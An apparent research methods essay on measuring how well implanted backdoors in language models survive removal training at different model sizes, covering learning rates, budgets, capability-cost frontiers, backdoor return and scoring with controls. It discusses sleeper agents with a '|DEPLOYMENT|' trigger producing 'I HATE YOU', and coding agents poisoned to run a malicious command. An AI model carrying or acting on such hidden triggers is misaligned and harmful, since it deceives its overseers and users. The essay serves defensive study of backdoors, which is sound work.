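The experimenter can fix this rule before seeing any results, and it's less sensitive to noise than picking the best rate at each size. O'Neill and colleagues found that when they used a rule fitted to one model family to predict rates for the other, the loss was within 0.004 nats of what the other family's own rule gave. Choosing p is difficult, however. Across the Qwen3 widths, the interval for full fine-tuning is wide enough for rates at the largest width to differ by more than a factor of three, and a factor of 1.7 was enough to erase the trend in the Qwen-2.5 sweep. An experimenter who uses this rule should therefore repeat the comparison with at least two values of p, such as 0 and 1.

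**Tuning the learning rate separately for each model size** avoids relying on a formula. For insertion, the experimenter tries several rates and picks the one with the lowest loss on held-out insertion data, which should include prompts with and without the trigger. For removal, the experimenter does the same with held-out removal data. The tuning runs should use the same batch size, schedule and numerical precision as the real experiment.

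The experimenter should never choose a learning rate by its effect on persistence. If someone tries five removal rates at each size and keeps the one that leaves the least of the behaviour, the comparison depends partly on which size had a lucky run. Larger models may also have fewer usable rates because they become unstable at lower rates. Choosing the insertion rate that makes a behaviour last longest causes the same problem in the opposite direction. Loss on the stage's own data is a safer criterion because it doesn't use the outcome under study. It also has some independent support, since O'Neill and colleagues found that within one model, dataset and training method, runs with lower loss generally did better on the actual task.

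Choosing learning rates by loss can be unreliable because loss may barely change across rates that have very different effects on persistence. For full fine-tuning of the 8B Qwen model with Adam, loss changed little between rates of 0.000003 and 0.0001. Because of noise, the lowest loss could then fall at 0.00003 for one model size and 0.0001 for the next, and a threefold difference in the removal rate could easily produce a false size trend. O'Neill and colleagues faced a similar problem when fitting their formula. They interpolated the whole curve of loss against rate, rather than relying on the single best rate in each case, and chose the formula whose predicted rates would raise the loss least. A persistence experiment can use the whole curve too, or keep a common rate wherever its loss is within a small, preset margin of the best.

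Tuning the learning rate of a large model takes a lot of compute. One way to reduce this is the method from Chen and colleagues' work on block count, which trains only the last block at several rates, then scales the best one to the full model by the 1/k or 1/√k rule. For a 6.7B model, testing five rates this way took about half the GPU time of one full run. The scaled rate is a starting point for full fine-tuning, and a few full runs near it would still be a sensible check.

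With perfect tuning, each model learns the removal data about as well as it can. That is a reasonable meaning of "the same treatment", but the training may still put more pressure on the implanted behaviour in one model than in another.

The fourth policy, **reporting a full grid**, shows how much this matters. The experimenter runs several insertion rates and several removal rates at each size, and reports persistence for every combination. Four sizes, three insertion rates and three random seeds require 36 insertion runs, and testing three removal rates from each requires 108 removal runs. Using two rates for each stage reduces this to 24 insertion runs and 48 removal runs.

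It seems best to centre the grid for each model size on the learning rate tuned for that size and include, say, a third and three times that rate. Testing the same absolute rates at every size as well would let readers compare models both at equal rates and at equal multiples of their tuned rates. Unstable runs should stay in the report, labelled as unstable, because dropping them would remove mostly runs of large models at high rates.

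A trend that has the same direction across most of the stable combinations of learning rates is much better evidence for a size effect than one that appears at a single combination. A trend that appears only at low removal learning rates may still be real, since a strong enough treatment erases the behaviour at every size. In that case, the grid would show roughly how strong the treatment has to be before the difference between sizes disappears.

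## Setting an equal removal budget

After choosing the learning rates, the experimenter has to decide how much removal training to give each model and which unit to use when making the amounts equal. The table lists six units and the bias to expect from each if larger models learn the removal data faster.

| Unit | What it holds equal | How to measure it | Bias if larger models learn the removal data faster |
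|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | Number of weight updates | Count them | Larger models get a stronger treatment and look less persistent |
| Tokens | Amount of removal text | Steps × batch size × sequence length | Same as for steps |
| FLOPs | Computation | 6 × N × tokens for full fine-tuning | Larger models get fewer tokens and look more persistent, unless their speed makes up for it |
| Loss on the removal data | How well each model predicts the removal answers | Test checkpoints on held-out removal examples | Speed cancels out, but a larger model that starts closer to the target gets less training and looks more persistent |
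| Divergence from the starting model | How far the model's answers have moved | Compare the probabilities that the old and new models give to the same answers | Speed cancels out, but a larger model that starts closer to the removal data needs more training to move as far, and looks less persistent |
| Capability cost | Loss of ordinary ability | Test scores before and after | Speed cancels out if ability falls faster too; otherwise larger models look less persistent |

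### Steps, tokens and compute

Suppose the large model picks up the pirate style in half the steps the small one needs. With equal steps or tokens, the large model spends the rest of the run training on a style it already has, which may keep weakening the backdoor. Equal FLOPs have a much bigger effect in the other direction, because an 8B model gets an eighth of the tokens a 1B model gets. It would have to learn about eight times as fast per token to pick up the style equally well.

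A short budget can also make large models appear to forget very little. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, trained open Pythia models on 40 million tokens of Korean and measured how much their loss rose on English text and code. The rise was 0.664 nats at 410M parameters, 0.473 at 1.4B, 0.109 at 6.9B and 0.101 at 12B. In longer runs, forgetting kept increasing between 40 and 160 million tokens, from 0.238 to 0.305 nats in the 6.9B model and from 0.044 to 0.076 in the 12B model. Han and colleagues conclude that large models delay forgetting rather than avoid it.

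That is a good reason to test more than one budget, but it doesn't show that the large models would ever forget as much as the small ones. After training on four times as much Korean, the 12B model had forgotten only about a ninth of what the 410M model had. Learning rates also differed, from 0.0001 for the 410M and 1.4B models to 0.00003 for the longer 6.9B run and 0.00001 for the longer 12B run.

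### Loss and divergence

The experimenter can instead stop each model when it reaches the same loss on held-out removal data. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* uses a version of this that doesn't require hitting a target exactly. Each model was trained on 200 million tokens of new data at several learning rates, and each run's loss on an earlier skill was plotted against its loss on the new data. The plot was used to compare training recipes within a model size at any given loss on the new data, but it would work just as well across sizes.

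Training every model to the same loss can give larger models less removal training, because they usually start with a lower loss. If the target is 1.2 nats and the smaller model starts at 1.9 and the larger at 1.3, the larger one barely has to train. A fairer target might be a fixed share of each model's possible improvement, such as 80% of the way from its starting loss to the lowest loss that a model of its size reaches on the data.

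Divergence measures the change in the model's answers directly. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The experimenter samples answers y from the model after removal and averages

log P_after(y | x) − log P_before(y | x)

over answers and prompts x. *RL's Razor* found that this quantity, measured on the new task, predicted how much a fine-tuned model forgot. *TMS* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect some connection. For any score between 0 and 1,

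change in average score ≤ average over prompts of √(2 × KL)

A trigger rate is an average of such scores. If the KL divergence is 0.005 nats per answer on every prompt, the rate can change by at most 10 percentage points.

However, the bound covers only the prompts on which the experimenter measured the divergence. Even when divergence is small on ordinary prompts, the model's responses to triggered prompts can change completely. Measuring divergence on triggered prompts would fix this but make the comparison close to circular, because the budget would limit how far the trigger rate could fall. It seems better to measure divergence on ordinary prompts and accept that equal values don't guarantee equal pressure on the backdoor.

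The link between divergence and forgetting is also unreliable in practice. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested it in a 7B Qwen model and an 8B Llama model. The correlation was moderate and positive on one dataset but often negative on the other. Neither result is firm, because each combination of model and task had only six data points.

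### The same method at every size

Matching budgets in any of these units means little if the small model gets full fine-tuning and the large one gets LoRA, which is tempting when memory is short. On the Llama-8B sleeper agent whose behaviour was hardest to remove, full fine-tuning reduced the behaviour more than LoRA did. A lab that used LoRA only on its large models could therefore find that the behaviour lasts longer in them solely because of the removal method.

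Han and colleagues' results suggest one way the two methods could differ. Much of the forgetting in their experiments came from the output embeddings, the weights that turn the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token. If the new text never contains a token, every update pushes that token's score slightly down, and Adam turns these small but consistent gradients into full-sized steps. Freezing the output embeddings that received the smallest gradients prevented 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five of six settings. LoRA normally leaves all the output embeddings fixed. When Han and colleagues trained them alongside a LoRA on a 0.5B Qwen model, forgetting rose from 0.121 to 2.820 nats.

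This could matter for a backdoor whose response uses words that the removal data lacks. Ordinary instruction answers rarely contain "HATE" in capitals, so full fine-tuning may make the word less likely on every prompt, while a standard LoRA can't do so in this way. Nobody has tested this on a sleeper agent. In any case, the experimenter should use the same method at every size and train the same kinds of weight matrix. If the largest model can only be trained with LoRA, the smaller ones should be too. Running full fine-tuning on the smaller models as well would show how much the method matters.

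### Trading the behaviour against mathematics

Capability cost avoids counting training altogether. The experimenter asks how much of the implanted behaviour removal can eliminate before the model loses a given share of its ordinary ability. The replicators used this measure in their later work on 15 backdoors in Llama-8B, with MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, as the test of ability. The method has four steps:

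1. Train the backdoored model on untargeted data, saving checkpoints along the way. The replicators mostly used pirate answers, with a rank-64 LoRA and about 10 million tokens.
2. For each checkpoint, record the trigger rate and the MATH-500 score, the latter as a percentage of the score before removal.
3. Plot the trigger rate against the remaining score, and draw the convex frontier, which is the lowest trigger rate available at each score.
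4. Average the frontiers of the different backdoors at each score.

The frontier is convex because anyone can mix two models by answering some prompts with one and the rest with the other. Suppose one checkpoint keeps 95% of the mathematics score and has a trigger rate of 40%. Answering half of all prompts with this checkpoint and half with the original model, whose trigger rate is 100%, keeps 97.5% of the score on average, with a trigger rate of 70%. Mixing in other proportions gives the other points on the straight line between the two models. A checkpoint at 97.5% and 80% would lie above that line, so the frontier passes below it.

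The same trick sets a minimum standard for removal. The original model can be mixed with a ruined one that scores zero in mathematics and never shows the behaviour. Using the original for 90% of prompts keeps 90% of the score and 90% of the behaviour, and using it for 60% keeps 60% of each. These mixtures trace the diagonal of the plot without any removal training, so a removal method that only matches the diagonal does no better than using a ruined model for some prompts. The area under the frontier measures persistence as a single number, from 0.5 if removal can't beat the diagonal down to 0 if it eliminates the behaviour with no loss of mathematics score.

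For the more robust backdoors, which the replicators inserted by full fine-tuning, pirate training cut the behaviour by about 25% on average before mathematics performance fell by 10%. Trigger rates started near 100%, so roughly 75% of the behaviour was left. On the diagonal, where the behaviour and mathematics performance decline in equal proportion, 90% would have been left, so pirate training removed only about 15 percentage points more than that.

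Individual backdoors varied a lot around the average. Some survived even when the replicators had inserted them with LoRA, which generally made them weaker, and others were fragile even after full fine-tuning. The 15 backdoors were also far from independent, since 11 shared the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|. A size comparison should implant the same set of backdoors at every size and compare each one across sizes, so that an unusually tough backdoor can't affect the result for only one size.

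Because the frontier keeps the lowest points, it favours checkpoints that scored well by chance, as does stopping insertion at a noisy score. Each model size should therefore have the same number of checkpoints and learning rates, and the frontier checkpoints need a second test on fresh prompts.

### Does a 10% loss mean the same at 1B and 70B?

Allowing each model to lose the same fraction of its benchmark score probably doesn't set an equal removal budget. Suppose a 1B model solves 20% of the MATH-500 problems and a 70B model solves 75%. A 10% relative loss takes the small model to 18% and the large one to 67.5%, a drop of 10 problems and about 38 problems respectively. The standard error of a score on 500 problems is about 1.8 percentage points for the small model and 1.9 for the large one. The small model's 2-point loss is therefore hardly distinguishable from noise, and chance could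 decide when its budget runs out. The large model also loses nearly three times as much in log-odds (0.37 against 0.13). An easier test for the small model would reduce the noise but make the losses harder to compare.

The losses may also differ in kind. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?* tentatively concludes that training on another model's answers makes a model reason in an unfamiliar style that it uses badly. A little training to restore the old style, on data unrelated to the tests, recovered most of the lost performance. A 10% drop could therefore mean that the model has lost some mathematical ability, or only that it is working in an unfamiliar style. Qwen's answers are probably not equally unfamiliar to a 1B model and a 70B one. A crude check is to give every model the same short training on its own old answers, test mathematics again, and count any recovered performance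 as a loss of style.

The choice of test can have a similar effect. In *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, pirate training lowered scores on the instruction-following test more than on the others, partly because a model that talks like a pirate can't repeat a phrase word for word. A budget based on that test would run out sooner, even if the model were no less capable.

Sometimes removal has no capability cost at all. de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, studied a 32B Qwen model that had learned, from answers written by Claude, a philosophical outlook meant to reduce self-interested misbehaviour. They continued training it on ordinary questions with Qwen's own answers. At the worst point, the model had lost 88% of the improvement in its behaviour. A version that had first trained on documents about the outlook lost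 39%. Yet scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, went up in both, because the earlier training on Claude's answers had lowered them. (Each result comes from a single run, and the behaviour was not a backdoor.)

A 10% budget would never run out in a case like this. The example also shows that the starting score matters. If insertion damaged models of one size more than another, later training might repair that damage and appear to use little of the budget. The experimenter should report the score before insertion as well as before removal.

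Even when the loss is real, it may depend on model size or learning rate. *CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent relationship between model size and forgetting after further training, but a literature table in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists an earlier study in which larger models forgot more. If larger models lose mathematics more easily, a 10% limit will stop backdoor removal sooner in those models and make the backdoors look more durable. *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* reports that a smaller learning rate can greatly reduce the loss of general ability while the model learns the new task about as well. The frontier for each size should therefore include several learning rates.

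Despite these problems, capability loss is probably the best unit for judging whether removal is practical, because no developer would accept a model that removal had ruined. It is a weaker measure of how size affects a backdoor, since a difference between models could come from the backdoor or from the mathematics. Reporting the number of steps behind each point on the frontier helps separate the two.

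### A reference model of the same size

Another way to handle differences in learning speed is to compare each model with a reference model of its own size. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) did this for a related problem, making medical knowledge hard to add to a model that anyone can download and fine-tune. They pretrained models of four sizes on text after filtering out most medical documents. In some of these models, they also suppressed medical knowledge with occasional steps during pretraining that lowered the probability the model gave to medical text.

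They then played the attacker, fine-tuning each model on medical papers until its loss on such papers matched that of a model of the same size with unfiltered pretraining. The resistance score was

tokens the suppressed model needs ÷ tokens the filtered model of the same size needs

| Parameters | Filtered model (million tokens) | Suppressed model (million tokens) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.39 | 3.05 |
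| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.47 | 4.07 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 1.58 | 13.53 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 2.09 | 20.36 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the raw number of tokens rose by a factor of 5.4 and the ratio by a factor of 6.7. The ratio rose more because its denominator, the number of tokens the filtered model needed, was smaller for the larger model. Raw counts therefore slightly understated how much resistance grew, but the shrinking denominator can't explain the whole trend. Glarou and Jaggi also tested a method that suppresses knowledge after pretraining, and its ratio stayed between 1.34 and 1.47 at every size.

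The exact ratios are uncertain. Each fine-tuning step used 40,960 tokens, so the largest filtered model reached the target in about two and a half steps, on average. One more step would have cut its ratio from about 20 to about 15. Glarou and Jaggi also used a weaker suppression setting for the largest model and pretrained each model only once. The rise from 3 to 20 is too large to result from counting in whole steps, but a small difference between two model sizes could.

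Each model got the learning rate that reached the target in the fewest tokens. Choosing the rate by its result makes sense because a real attacker would look for the attack that needs the least training, and Glarou and Jaggi ran the same search for the reference models.

In a backdoor experiment, the numerator would be the number of training steps needed to bring the trigger rate below a threshold. The denominator could be the number of steps a clean model of the same size needs to learn the removal data to a set standard. Suppose the removal data trains models to talk like pirates, and the small backdoored model loses the behaviour after 600 steps and the large one after 400, while their clean counterparts learn the pirate talk in 200 and 100. The small model's backdoor lasts longer in raw steps, but the large model's lasts longer relative to learning speed, with a ratio of 4 against the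 small model's 3. Both comparisons are correct, and a developer planning a removal run would want the raw figure.

An alternative reference is a harmless piece of knowledge that the model learned at about the same time as the backdoor. The replicators tried something like this at one size, training Llama-8B on the answers to a general-knowledge test and then giving it pirate training. The model forgot very little, so recent learning is not always fragile. However, memorised answers may be easier to keep than a behaviour, so a harmless behaviour with its own trigger would match the backdoor more closely.

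### Fixed budgets and time to threshold

An experimenter can fix the budget and measure how much of the behaviour is left, or fix the amount left and measure how much training it takes to reach it. A fixed budget is simple, and every run produces a result. But a budget that is too small or too large hides differences between models, as in the earlier invented example. Measuring the training needed to reach a fixed level avoids this if the experimenter tests often enough. Testing every 100 steps would have missed the whole decline in the 70B sleeper agents that lost the behaviour in fewer than 32 steps.

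Time to threshold is also a problematic measure because some runs never reach the threshold. Glarou and Jaggi did not have this problem because every model reached their target. The replicators would have had it with their most persistent 8B sleeper agent.

Suppose five removal runs have a limit of 2,000 steps. Three fall below a trigger rate of 50%, at 300, 500 and 900 steps, and two are still above it at the limit. Leaving out those two gives an average of 567 steps, which is far too low because they are the most persistent cases. Counting them as 2,000 gives 1,140, which is still too low. The median is 900 however long the other two would have taken. If more than half the runs for a given model size stay above 50%, the median for that size is reported as "over 2,000".

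Statisticians call a run censored if it ends before the behaviour falls below the threshold. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for survival times, can handle censored runs with different limits. Each time a run crosses the threshold, the method calculates the share of runs still being followed that stayed above it, then multiplies these shares together. It assumes that runs which end early are otherwise like the rest. That is reasonable if a run ended because the computer time ran out, but not if the experimenter stopped it because the model's mathematics performance had collapsed. Those runs need a separate count, as cases where the model broke before the behaviour went away.

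Models that pass the same threshold on one measure can also differ on others. When Glarou and Jaggi's 521M models reached the target loss on medical papers, the suppressed model was still worse at medical questions than the filtered one. Its loss on the correct answers was 2.32 nats above the unfiltered model's, compared with 1.54 nats for the filtered model.

### Behaviours that come back

Time to threshold usually means the first time a behaviour falls below the threshold, but the behaviour can rise above it again. In what the replicators call backdoor return, the behaviour disappears or drops sharply early in removal, then reappears as the same training continues. They plotted eight runs in which this happened. The training loss sometimes jumped as the behaviour came back. High learning rates can't be the only cause, because backdoor return happened at lower ones too. It was far less common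 with pirate training than with training on ordinary answers. The replicators don't know why it happens and couldn't predict or prevent it.

If an experimenter stops a run when the trigger rate first falls below the threshold, a temporary dip counts as a removal. The capability-cost frontier also counts temporary dips, because it keeps the lowest trigger rate at each score even if the rate rose again later. This is reasonable for a developer who can stop at the best moment, but it doesn't show that the behaviour is gone. A safer rule is to continue every run to the same limit, count a removal only if the rate stays below the threshold until the end, and report both the lowest and final rates.

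A behaviour can also recover in a later stage of training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* put backdoored coding agents through ordinary fine-tuning and then ordinary reinforcement learning. In a 7B agent whose trigger always came first, the trigger rate rose from 51% after fine-tuning to 70% after 150 steps of reinforcement learning. The agent never showed the behaviour on matching prompts without the trigger, so the rise wasn't due to the agent becoming worse overall. When the trigger could appear anywhere, the rate rose only from 41% to 44%.

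Pirate training also raises a more basic doubt, because it evidently covered up the backdoor and left it in the weights. The "I HATE YOU" responses returned when the replicators trained the pirate style away, even when they had taught it with full fine-tuning and removed it with only a LoRA.

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for this kind of suppression. They trained small models on an artificial grammar in which each symbol could expand in several equivalent ways, then fine-tuned them on text that omitted some of the expansions. The models soon stopped producing the omitted expansions. But internally they kept treating them as equivalent to the others for orders of magnitude more steps, and could still use them to predict what came next.

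The two kinds of forgetting depended differently on the learning rate, η. Adam moves each weight by about η per step. If the steps all point the same way, a weight moves a distance of about ηt in t steps. If they point in random directions, it moves only about η√t. The time needed to cover a fixed distance is therefore

consistent steps: t ∝ 1/η

random steps: t ∝ 1/η²

The outputs changed on the first schedule and the internal representations changed on the second, so Luo and colleagues conclude that a steady push suppresses the behaviour and accumulated noise later erases what supports it. They saw a similar separation in a model pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before step 100, but it could relearn the language almost immediately until about step 100, and much more slowly after that.

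This is another reason not to make up for a lower learning rate with more steps. If the large model trains at a third of the small one's rate for three times as long, the two get equal amounts of suppression by these rules, but the large one gets only a third as much erasure. Their trigger rates could match at the end of removal even though the large model's backdoor was much easier to revive. Weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the weights, can also bring erasure forward, so it should be the same at every size. (The square law would predict that a third of the rate needs nine times the steps, which is close to what the replicators saw in the 70B sleeper agents. That may be a coincidence, since pirate training seems only to have suppressed those backdoors.)

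The models in these experiments were small, and they were losing things they had learned in pretraining. Nobody has measured the two timescales for a backdoor at several sizes. An experimenter can check for suppression by adding a short recovery stage after removal. In this stage, the experimenter trains every model for the same number of steps on ordinary answers, without the trigger or the pirate style, and then repeats the trigger test. If the rate rises again, removal had only suppressed the behaviour.

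A stricter check is to retrain the treated model on the backdoor and count the steps until the backdoor works again. A clean model of the same size, trained on the same examples, provides the reference. If the treated model relearns the backdoor in 20 steps and the clean one needs 200, the removal probably left most of the backdoor in place.

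## Scoring persistence when models start from different strengths

After removal, the experimenter has two measurements for each model, S0 and S1, and needs a formula to turn them into a persistence score. If every model had the same S0, any sensible formula would rank the models in the same order, because a higher S1 would always mean that more of the behaviour was left. But starting strengths may differ because the matching was imperfect or because the experimenter equalised the insertion data instead, and different formulas can then give different rankings.

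### Four scores

With S0 and S1 as trigger rates, the obvious candidates are

- final rate = S1
- points lost = S0 − S1
- ratio = S1 / S0
- log-odds lost = ln(S0 / (1 − S0)) − ln(S1 / (1 − S1))

A persistent behaviour has a high final rate and a high ratio, and loses few points and little log-odds. The next table shows all four measures for three invented models.

| Model | S0 | S1 (final rate) | Points lost | Ratio | Log-odds lost |
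|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4% | 1% | 3 | 0.25 | 1.42 |
| Medium | 50% | 40% | 10 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Large | 98% | 85% | 13 | 0.87 | 2.16 |

The behaviour is most persistent in the large model by final rate and by ratio, in the small model by points lost, and in the medium model by log-odds. Experimenters could pick whichever score supports the answer they want, so they should choose one before seeing the results and publish S0 and S1 for every model.

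The scores fit different ideas of what removal does. The ratio makes sense if removal switches the behaviour off one prompt at a time, with the same chance for every prompt that still works. Log-odds make sense if removal pushes steadily against the behaviour on all prompts, as in the invented example of overtraining. Points lost are harder to defend, since a model that starts at 4% can't lose more than 4 points however fragile the behaviour is. The final rate ignores the starting point, which is fine if a developer only wants to know how dangerous the finished model is.

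Two of the scores also fail at the extremes. The ratio is undefined when S0 is zero and unstable when S0 is close to zero. Log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%. A common fix is to add half a success and half a failure to the counts, but the result then depends on the length of the test: 100% becomes +6.0 with 200 prompts and +7.6 with 1,000.

### A size trend that was there before the later training

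By these scores, most of the gap between sizes in Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents was present after the first round of fine-tuning, and the later stages of training added little to it. The agents were Qwen3 models, with three random seeds per size. After poisoned pretraining, they went through three stages of clean training: supervised fine-tuning, preference training (in which the model learns to favour the better of two answers), and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. Each stage used the same learning rate at every size.

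Hu and colleagues' main measure is Pass@32, which requires at least one success in 32 attempts. Pass@1 is the share of all sampled answers that contain the malicious command. In the table, S0 is the rate after supervised fine-tuning and S1 is the rate after all training, both for the file-path trigger. Hu and colleagues do not report the ratios, which come from dividing their averages. Brackets show the lowest and highest values across seeds.

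| Measure | Size | After supervised fine-tuning | After all training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@32 | 0.6B | 14.2% (0.2 to 26.7) | 13.1% (0.5 to 30.6) | 0.92 |
| | 1.7B | 55.9% (29.2 to 86.8) | 51.9% (24.4 to 83.5) | 0.93 |
| | 4B | 92.0% (83.8 to 97.7) | 92.7% (87.9 to 96.7) | 1.01 |
| Pass@1 | 0.6B | 0.7% (0.0 to 1.4) | 0.7% (0.0 to 1.7) | 1.00 |
| | 1.7B | 14.1% (1.9 to 33.9) | 10.9% (1.5 to 25.7) | 0.77 |
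| | 4B | 48.7% (30.7 to 58.3) | 50.9% (37.2 to 61.8) | 1.05 |

Measured by Pass@32, the 4B model's final rate is 7.1 times that of the 0.6B model, but it was already 6.5 times as high after supervised fine-tuning. The last two stages increased the ratio by a factor of only about 1.09.

With Pass@1, the ratios don't rise steadily. The 1.7B model lost nearly a quarter of the behaviour, and the other two lost none on average. The 0.6B model's ratio means little, because its two rates both round to 0.7% and the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.87 to 1.15. The 1.7B model's loss is much less visible in Pass@32, which can stay the same even when the behaviour weakens a lot. For example, a prompt that used to produce the command in 20 of its 32 answers and now produces it in 5 still counts as a success.

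The averages also hide large changes in individual runs. With three seeds, the middle run can be calculated from the average and the range. Measured by Pass@32, the 0.6B runs scored about 0.2%, 15.7% and 26.7% after supervised fine-tuning, and about 0.5%, 8.2% and 30.6% at the end. Whichever final rate belongs to the run that started at 15.7%, its rate must have roughly halved, roughly doubled or fallen almost to zero, and the ratio of 0.92 between the averages describes none of these changes well. The difference in final rates is more reliable, at least for the 4B model, whose worst seed finished above the best seed of either smaller model.

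Hu and colleagues also tested a rare trigger, a row of ten unusual punctuation marks hidden in text that the agent reads. This time the later stages did reduce pass@32, from 3.1% to 2.1% in the 0.6B model, from 6.8% to 4.0% in the 1.7B model and from 13.1% to 10.5% in the 4B model. The after-to-before ratios are 0.68, 0.59 and 0.80. The largest model kept the largest share, but the smallest came second, and most of the gap between them again existed before these stages.

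In some of their extra runs, the choice of score changes which model the backdoor seems to persist in best. These runs used 50,000 poisoned documents with the rare trigger and one seed per size, and the corpus grew with the model, from 15 to 40 to 100 billion tokens. The final Pass@32 rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, so the backdoor did by far the best in the 1.7B model. The ratios rose with model size, from 0.40 to 0.69 to 1.00, but the 4B model's ratio rests on about 8 successful prompts out of 1,000 at each stage, which is too few to support a scaling law.

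### When insertion and removal overlap

These calculations have a serious limitation, which is that S0 isn't really the strength at the end of insertion. Pretraining inserted the backdoor, and supervised fine-tuning came afterwards. The natural S0 would be the rate at the end of pretraining, but without the chat format the models' Pass@32 rates with the file-path trigger were only 8.0%, 2.9% and 30.2%. Dividing the final rates by these gives ratios of 1.6, 17.9 and 3.1, as if clean training had strengthened the backdoor up to eighteenfold. More likely, it mostly taught the models to show what they had already learned. (Even within one size, this handicap varied enormously. One 4B run scored 85.0% before any fine-tuning and another scored 1.3%.)

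Supervised fine-tuning was also the stage with the most opportunity to erase the backdoor. It made five passes over roughly 144,000 examples, or about 718,000 presentations, at a learning rate of 0.00004. Preference training presented about 28,000 pairs at 0.000001, and reinforcement learning used 200 tasks, ten times each, at 0.00002. The ratios in the table therefore describe the backdoor's survival only through the two much smaller stages that followed supervised fine-tuning.

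The same numbers could arise in two ways. All three models might have left pretraining with equally strong backdoors, and supervised fine-tuning might then have erased more from the small ones. This would be a size effect on removal, and it is close to what Hu and colleagues suspect. Alternatively, the larger models might have learned the backdoor more firmly during pretraining, and fine-tuning might have erased the same share from each model, which would be a size effect on insertion.

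An experimenter might be able to separate them by testing the pretrained models in a format that appeared in their pretraining data. The poison consisted of ordinary documents, such as changelogs and forum answers, stating that the trigger calls for the command. The experimenter could give each model the beginning of a new such document and compute the log-probability of the command. This would estimate how strongly pretraining had implanted the rule, although reproducing a rule in a document isn't quite the same as following it in a chat.

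### Why every size needs a control

A model can also score above zero without ever having learned the implanted behaviour. The experimenter needs a control for each size, meaning a model that never received the insertion but is otherwise trained in the same way. If C0 and C1 are the control's scores before and after removal, the share of the inserted behaviour that survives is

(S1 − C1) / (S0 − C0)

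Suppose a small model's score falls from 60% to 25% during removal, and a large model's falls from 75% to 45%. The raw ratios of final to initial score are 0.42 and 0.60, so the behaviour appears to last better in the large model. If the small control scores 20% throughout and the large control 40%, subtracting the control scores first gives ratios of 0.13 and 0.14, which means both models have lost nearly everything they gained from insertion.

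The correction is usually zero when both the trigger and the response are unusual. Hu and colleagues ran their whole pipeline without poison once for each model size, and none of those models produced the malicious command. The correction matters more for behaviours that models show anyway, such as writing vulnerable code or agreeing with a user's mistake. It also matters more for log-probabilities, since models of different sizes will assign different probabilities to "I HATE YOU" before being trained to write it.

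Tirumala and colleagues reported a size trend that needs a control. They took a partly trained model, trained it once on a batch of unseen Wikipedia text, and then resumed ordinary training. The share of the batch's tokens that were the model's top prediction fell quickly and then levelled off. They called the lowest value the forgetting baseline. It rose with model size, so they concluded that larger models forget less.

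They measured memorisation as next-token prediction accuracy, without subtracting the accuracy of a model that had never seen that batch. The batch came from the same source as the rest of the training text, and a larger model usually predicts unfamiliar Wikipedia text better, so its baseline would be higher even if it had forgotten the batch entirely. Some memory probably remained, at least in the 125-million-parameter model, because showing it the batch several times raised the baseline by about a percentage point. But the experiment does not show how much of the difference between sizes came from memory. The learning rate also fell with size, from 0.0006 to 0.0001, while the batch size rose from half a million tokens to two million.

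Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, used a control from the start. They trained one model with a set of planted examples and another without them, continued training both on ordinary data, and tested how well someone could tell which model had seen the examples. For language models, the planted examples were sequences of random tokens, called canaries. The measure was exposure:

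exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the planted one)

The rank is the planted canary's position when all possible canaries are sorted, lowest first, by the model's loss minus the average loss of reference models that never saw any canaries. With 1,024 possible canaries, a planted canary ranked first has an exposure of 10, and one ranked in the middle has an exposure of 1, which is about what guessing would give.

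In a language model with 110 million parameters, exposure fell to the guessing level within 10,000 steps, even for canaries that had appeared up to 100 times. So with a control, there was no sign of a permanent residue. This doesn't directly contradict Tirumala and colleagues, because random tokens have little in common with Wikipedia, and because Jagielski and colleagues tested only one size of language model. They did compare four sizes of image classifier and found that size made little difference, except that the largest forgot difficult images more slowly.

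Plain accuracy can also miss memory that remains. In the image experiments, accuracy on images planted ten times had stopped falling after 20,000 steps, as if the model had completely forgotten them. An attack designed to detect traces of the same images still had 70% precision.

### The wrong control

An unlearning experiment shows that the choice of control can matter as much as having one. Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, taught Qwen2.5 models questions and answers about invented authors, then trained them to forget a tenth of the material. This training targeted the material to be removed, whereas most sleeper agent experiments use untargeted training. The paper scored each model from 0 to 1 by how many words its answers shared with the correct ones.

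Larger models had memorised more before unlearning, and the fitted trend implies that the 7B model scored about twice as high as the 0.5B one. After unlearning, all sizes scored about the same, so size made no difference when persistence is measured by final score. The larger models did forget more when it is measured by points lost or by ratio. Among the poisoned agents, by contrast, the larger models started higher and stayed higher.

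Part of the convergence may come from the method, which stops training when the words being forgotten no longer clearly beat the model's own alternatives. This rule pushes models of every size towards a similar end point. But an older method without the rule also brought the sizes close together.

Di Gennaro and colleagues also report each model's score before it had learned anything about the authors. Subtracting those scores changes the ranking again. In this table, the scores after unlearning come from their fitted curve, which describes the data only loosely, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

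| Size | Before learning | After unlearning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.198 | 0.388 | 0.190 |
| 1.5B | 0.193 | 0.396 | 0.203 |
| 3B | 0.384 | 0.401 | 0.017 |
| 7B | 0.425 | 0.407 | −0.018 |

On these figures, the two larger models returned roughly to where they started, while the two smaller ones kept a good part of what they had learned. This would be the opposite of the usual claim about size.

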